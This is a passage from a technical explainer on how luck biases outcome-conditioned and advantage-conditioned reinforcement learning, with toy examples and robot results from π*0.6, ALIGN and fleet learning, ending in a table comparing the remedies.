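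The third set of tests used robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, with random noise added to their movements. Dichotomy of control generally beat the Decision Transformer, and its lead was largest on harder tasks such as controlling a humanoid. But another method also generally beat the Decision Transformer, even though it only limited how much information about the future its code contained and did not separate luck from behaviour. So some of the gain probably came from conditioning on a richer description than a single number.

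Luck can also affect the choice of the best code when the record is small. Suppose 100 kinds of behaviour each succeed half the time, and the record contains four runs of each. About six of them will have succeeded all four times, so an agent that relies on these averages will pick one of those and expect it to succeed every time. The consistency theorem assumes perfect estimates, which excludes this problem. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that their method is weak at stitching, or combining the good parts of different runs.

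### Assuming a good action instead of a good ending

Advantage conditioning assumes that the next action is better than average, instead of assuming that the whole task succeeds. Whether the commuter arrives by nine depends on her bus, her tram and her later choices, but Q(s,a) and V(s) already average over these. Whether an action has a positive advantage therefore depends only on the state and the action, so assuming that it does cannot change the probability of any next state for a given state and action. At each state, the agent uses the formula for a single decision, with a success rate of 1 for actions with a positive advantage and 0 for the rest.

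A commuter who assumes a positive advantage will always cycle, and will arrive on time on 75% of mornings, compared with 64.6% if she assumes that she arrives by nine. Under the same assumption of a positive advantage, the traveller at the bay will always take the road.

Conditioning on a positive advantage does not correct the agent's assumptions about its later actions. In the mountain race, the ridge has an advantage of −0.125 under the starting policy, so a runner who assumes a positive advantage always takes the forest and wins 75% of the time. Further rounds do not help, because no new runner takes the ridge and finds that it has become safe. Unlike repeated conditioning on success, a strict cut-off can remove the exploration that would have corrected the values.

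*π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot model of the same name that Physical Intelligence trained with this method. The model turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Its value function is a separate network that predicts how many steps remain until the task succeeds. Each step has a reward of −1, and failure carries a large penalty. The developers add "Advantage: positive" to the model's input when a recorded action's estimated advantage is above a threshold, and "Advantage: negative" otherwise. The model trains on actions with both labels, and the developers set the label to positive when the robot is working.

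Amin and colleagues cite a guarantee that an agent using this kind of method never does worse than its starting policy if it reweights actions by an increasing function of their true advantage. In practice, developers have to estimate the advantage from runs whose outcomes were already affected by luck.

### How luck gets back into the estimate

Amin and colleagues estimate the advantage of an action from what happened over the next N steps:

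estimate = rewards over N steps + V(state reached after N steps) − V(current state)

The estimate uses the rewards actually received over a window of N steps. When the model is fine-tuned on a particular task, N is 50, or about a second at the robot's control rate. Since every step before the end has a reward of −1, the rewards nearly always add up to −50, whatever the robot does. Luck therefore affects the estimate mainly through the state the robot reaches. If a careless tug happens to leave a shirt flat, the tug can be labeled positive.

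During the earlier general training, N covers the rest of the episode. The estimate then compares the final result with what the value function predicted, so it includes all the luck along the way. Amin and colleagues chose this version because it needs only one value prediction per example, though they acknowledge that it is noisier.

The traveller's trips show how much the estimate matters. His overall success rate is 0.38, and the value of his situation changes to 0.9 if he finds the ferry running, 0.1 if he does not, and 0.5 if he takes the road. Assuming a positive label gives these results:

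| What earns a positive label | Chance of choosing the ferry | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| True advantage above 0 | 0% | 50% |
| Value of the situation reached, minus 0.38, above 0 | 17% | 46% |
| Final outcome, minus 0.38, above 0 | 34% | 42% |
| Value of the situation reached, minus 0.38, above 0.2 | 100% | 26% |

Conditioning on the final outcome is the same as assuming success. Looking only one step ahead removes part of the luck, because the value function averages over everything after that step. But if the threshold for a positive label is too high, only trips when the ferry was running get one, and the traveler does worse than under his starting policy.

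Amin and colleagues usually set the threshold so that about 40% of the robot's recorded actions counted as positive. For folding T-shirts and shorts, they allowed only about 10%, because the robot already succeeded often and they wanted it to work faster. A stricter threshold selects more strongly for both luck and skill. The harm is probably small if chance matters little within a second of movement, but they did not measure it.

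### Results on robots

The robots made espresso, assembled boxes and folded laundry. After learning from its own attempts, the final model completed more than twice as many tasks per hour as before at making espresso and folding varied laundry, and its failure rate fell by about half. It succeeded more than 90% of the time at everything except the varied laundry. In a stricter test, a shirt had to end up with its collar facing up. The robot learned to do this 97% of the time after two rounds of 600 attempts.

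Policies trained with advantage conditioning also completed far more laundry tasks per hour than policies trained on the same data with PPO or with a method that gave more weight to imitating actions with higher estimated advantages. None of the comparisons included a policy conditioned on the final outcome, so they do not show how much of the improvement came from removing luck. Amin and colleagues also used human corrections for some tasks and labelled every correction positive.

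A successor, *ALIGN* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), replaced the value function with a network that compares two moments about 50 frames apart and predicts whether the label should be positive. The network learned from examples in which the later moment was more than 30 frames further into a run. *ALIGN* also fed the label into every layer of the part of the model that produces movements, so that it had more influence than a phrase in the instructions would.

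Their robot stacked bowls in 27 of 30 attempts, compared with 17 of 30 for the best earlier version of advantage conditioning, and hung up keys in 17 of 30, compared with 10 of 30. The difference for the keys is small enough that chance could explain much of it. On the bowls, the new labels also agreed better with human judgements, scoring 87.5% against 82.5% on a measure that combines missed and false positives.

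These results support clearer labels, but they do not show that the labels contain less luck. Wang and colleagues state that their training signal represents local progress, not a calibrated advantage. If a robot makes progress because an object happens to slide into place, the label will still be positive.

Robots can also learn well without any of these remedies. In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), up to 96 robots pooled their runs and imitated only the successful ones, with no value function or advantage estimate. When a robot failed, the system searched for successful runs that had passed through similar situations and trained on those more often. Success rates on five tasks reached 93.3% to 99.2%, with 120 trials per task. The rate for packaging phones rose from 79.2% to 98.3%.

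This is consistent with Russo's theorem, because the goals were yes-or-no and the robots kept collecting new runs. The search for similar situations also gives extra weight to the few successful runs that passed through bad situations.

### How the remedies compare

| Remedy | Random transitions | Later actions | Role of a learned value function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-transition inference | True odds by construction | Follow the new policy | Optional, since the agent can learn directly from its own runs |
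| ESPER | True odds if the groups reveal nothing about luck | Follow the chosen group's behaviour | Gives each group its average return |
| Dichotomy of control | True odds, including for random rewards, if the constraints hold | Follow the chosen code's behaviour | Ranks the codes |
| Advantage conditioning | True odds only if the estimate averages over luck | Assumed to follow the old policy until the next round | Decides every label |

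Fixed-transition inference has the strongest guarantee but is hardest to apply to a fixed record, because the agent has to evaluate a policy that nobody has followed. ESPER and dichotomy of control avoid this by choosing among behaviours that the record already contains. In the mountain race, either could find the runs that took the ridge and then the good turn, and imitate them in a single round. But if no recorded run contains all the right moves, neither method is designed to build one from parts of different runs.

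Advantage conditioning can combine good actions from different runs because it labels every action separately. It depends most heavily on the value function, so a systematic error there can mislead the agent at every step. For example, if the value function rates a half-folded shirt too highly, every action that leads to one will look better than it is.

None of these works tests all four remedies on the same task, so the choice between them depends mainly on the developer's data and goal. A developer whose agent can practise freely towards a yes-or-no goal may not need any of them, since repeated conditioning on success already improves the policy. The remedies are most useful when the agent must learn from a fixed record of good and bad behaviour, or when the goal is a high score that a lucky run can reach.
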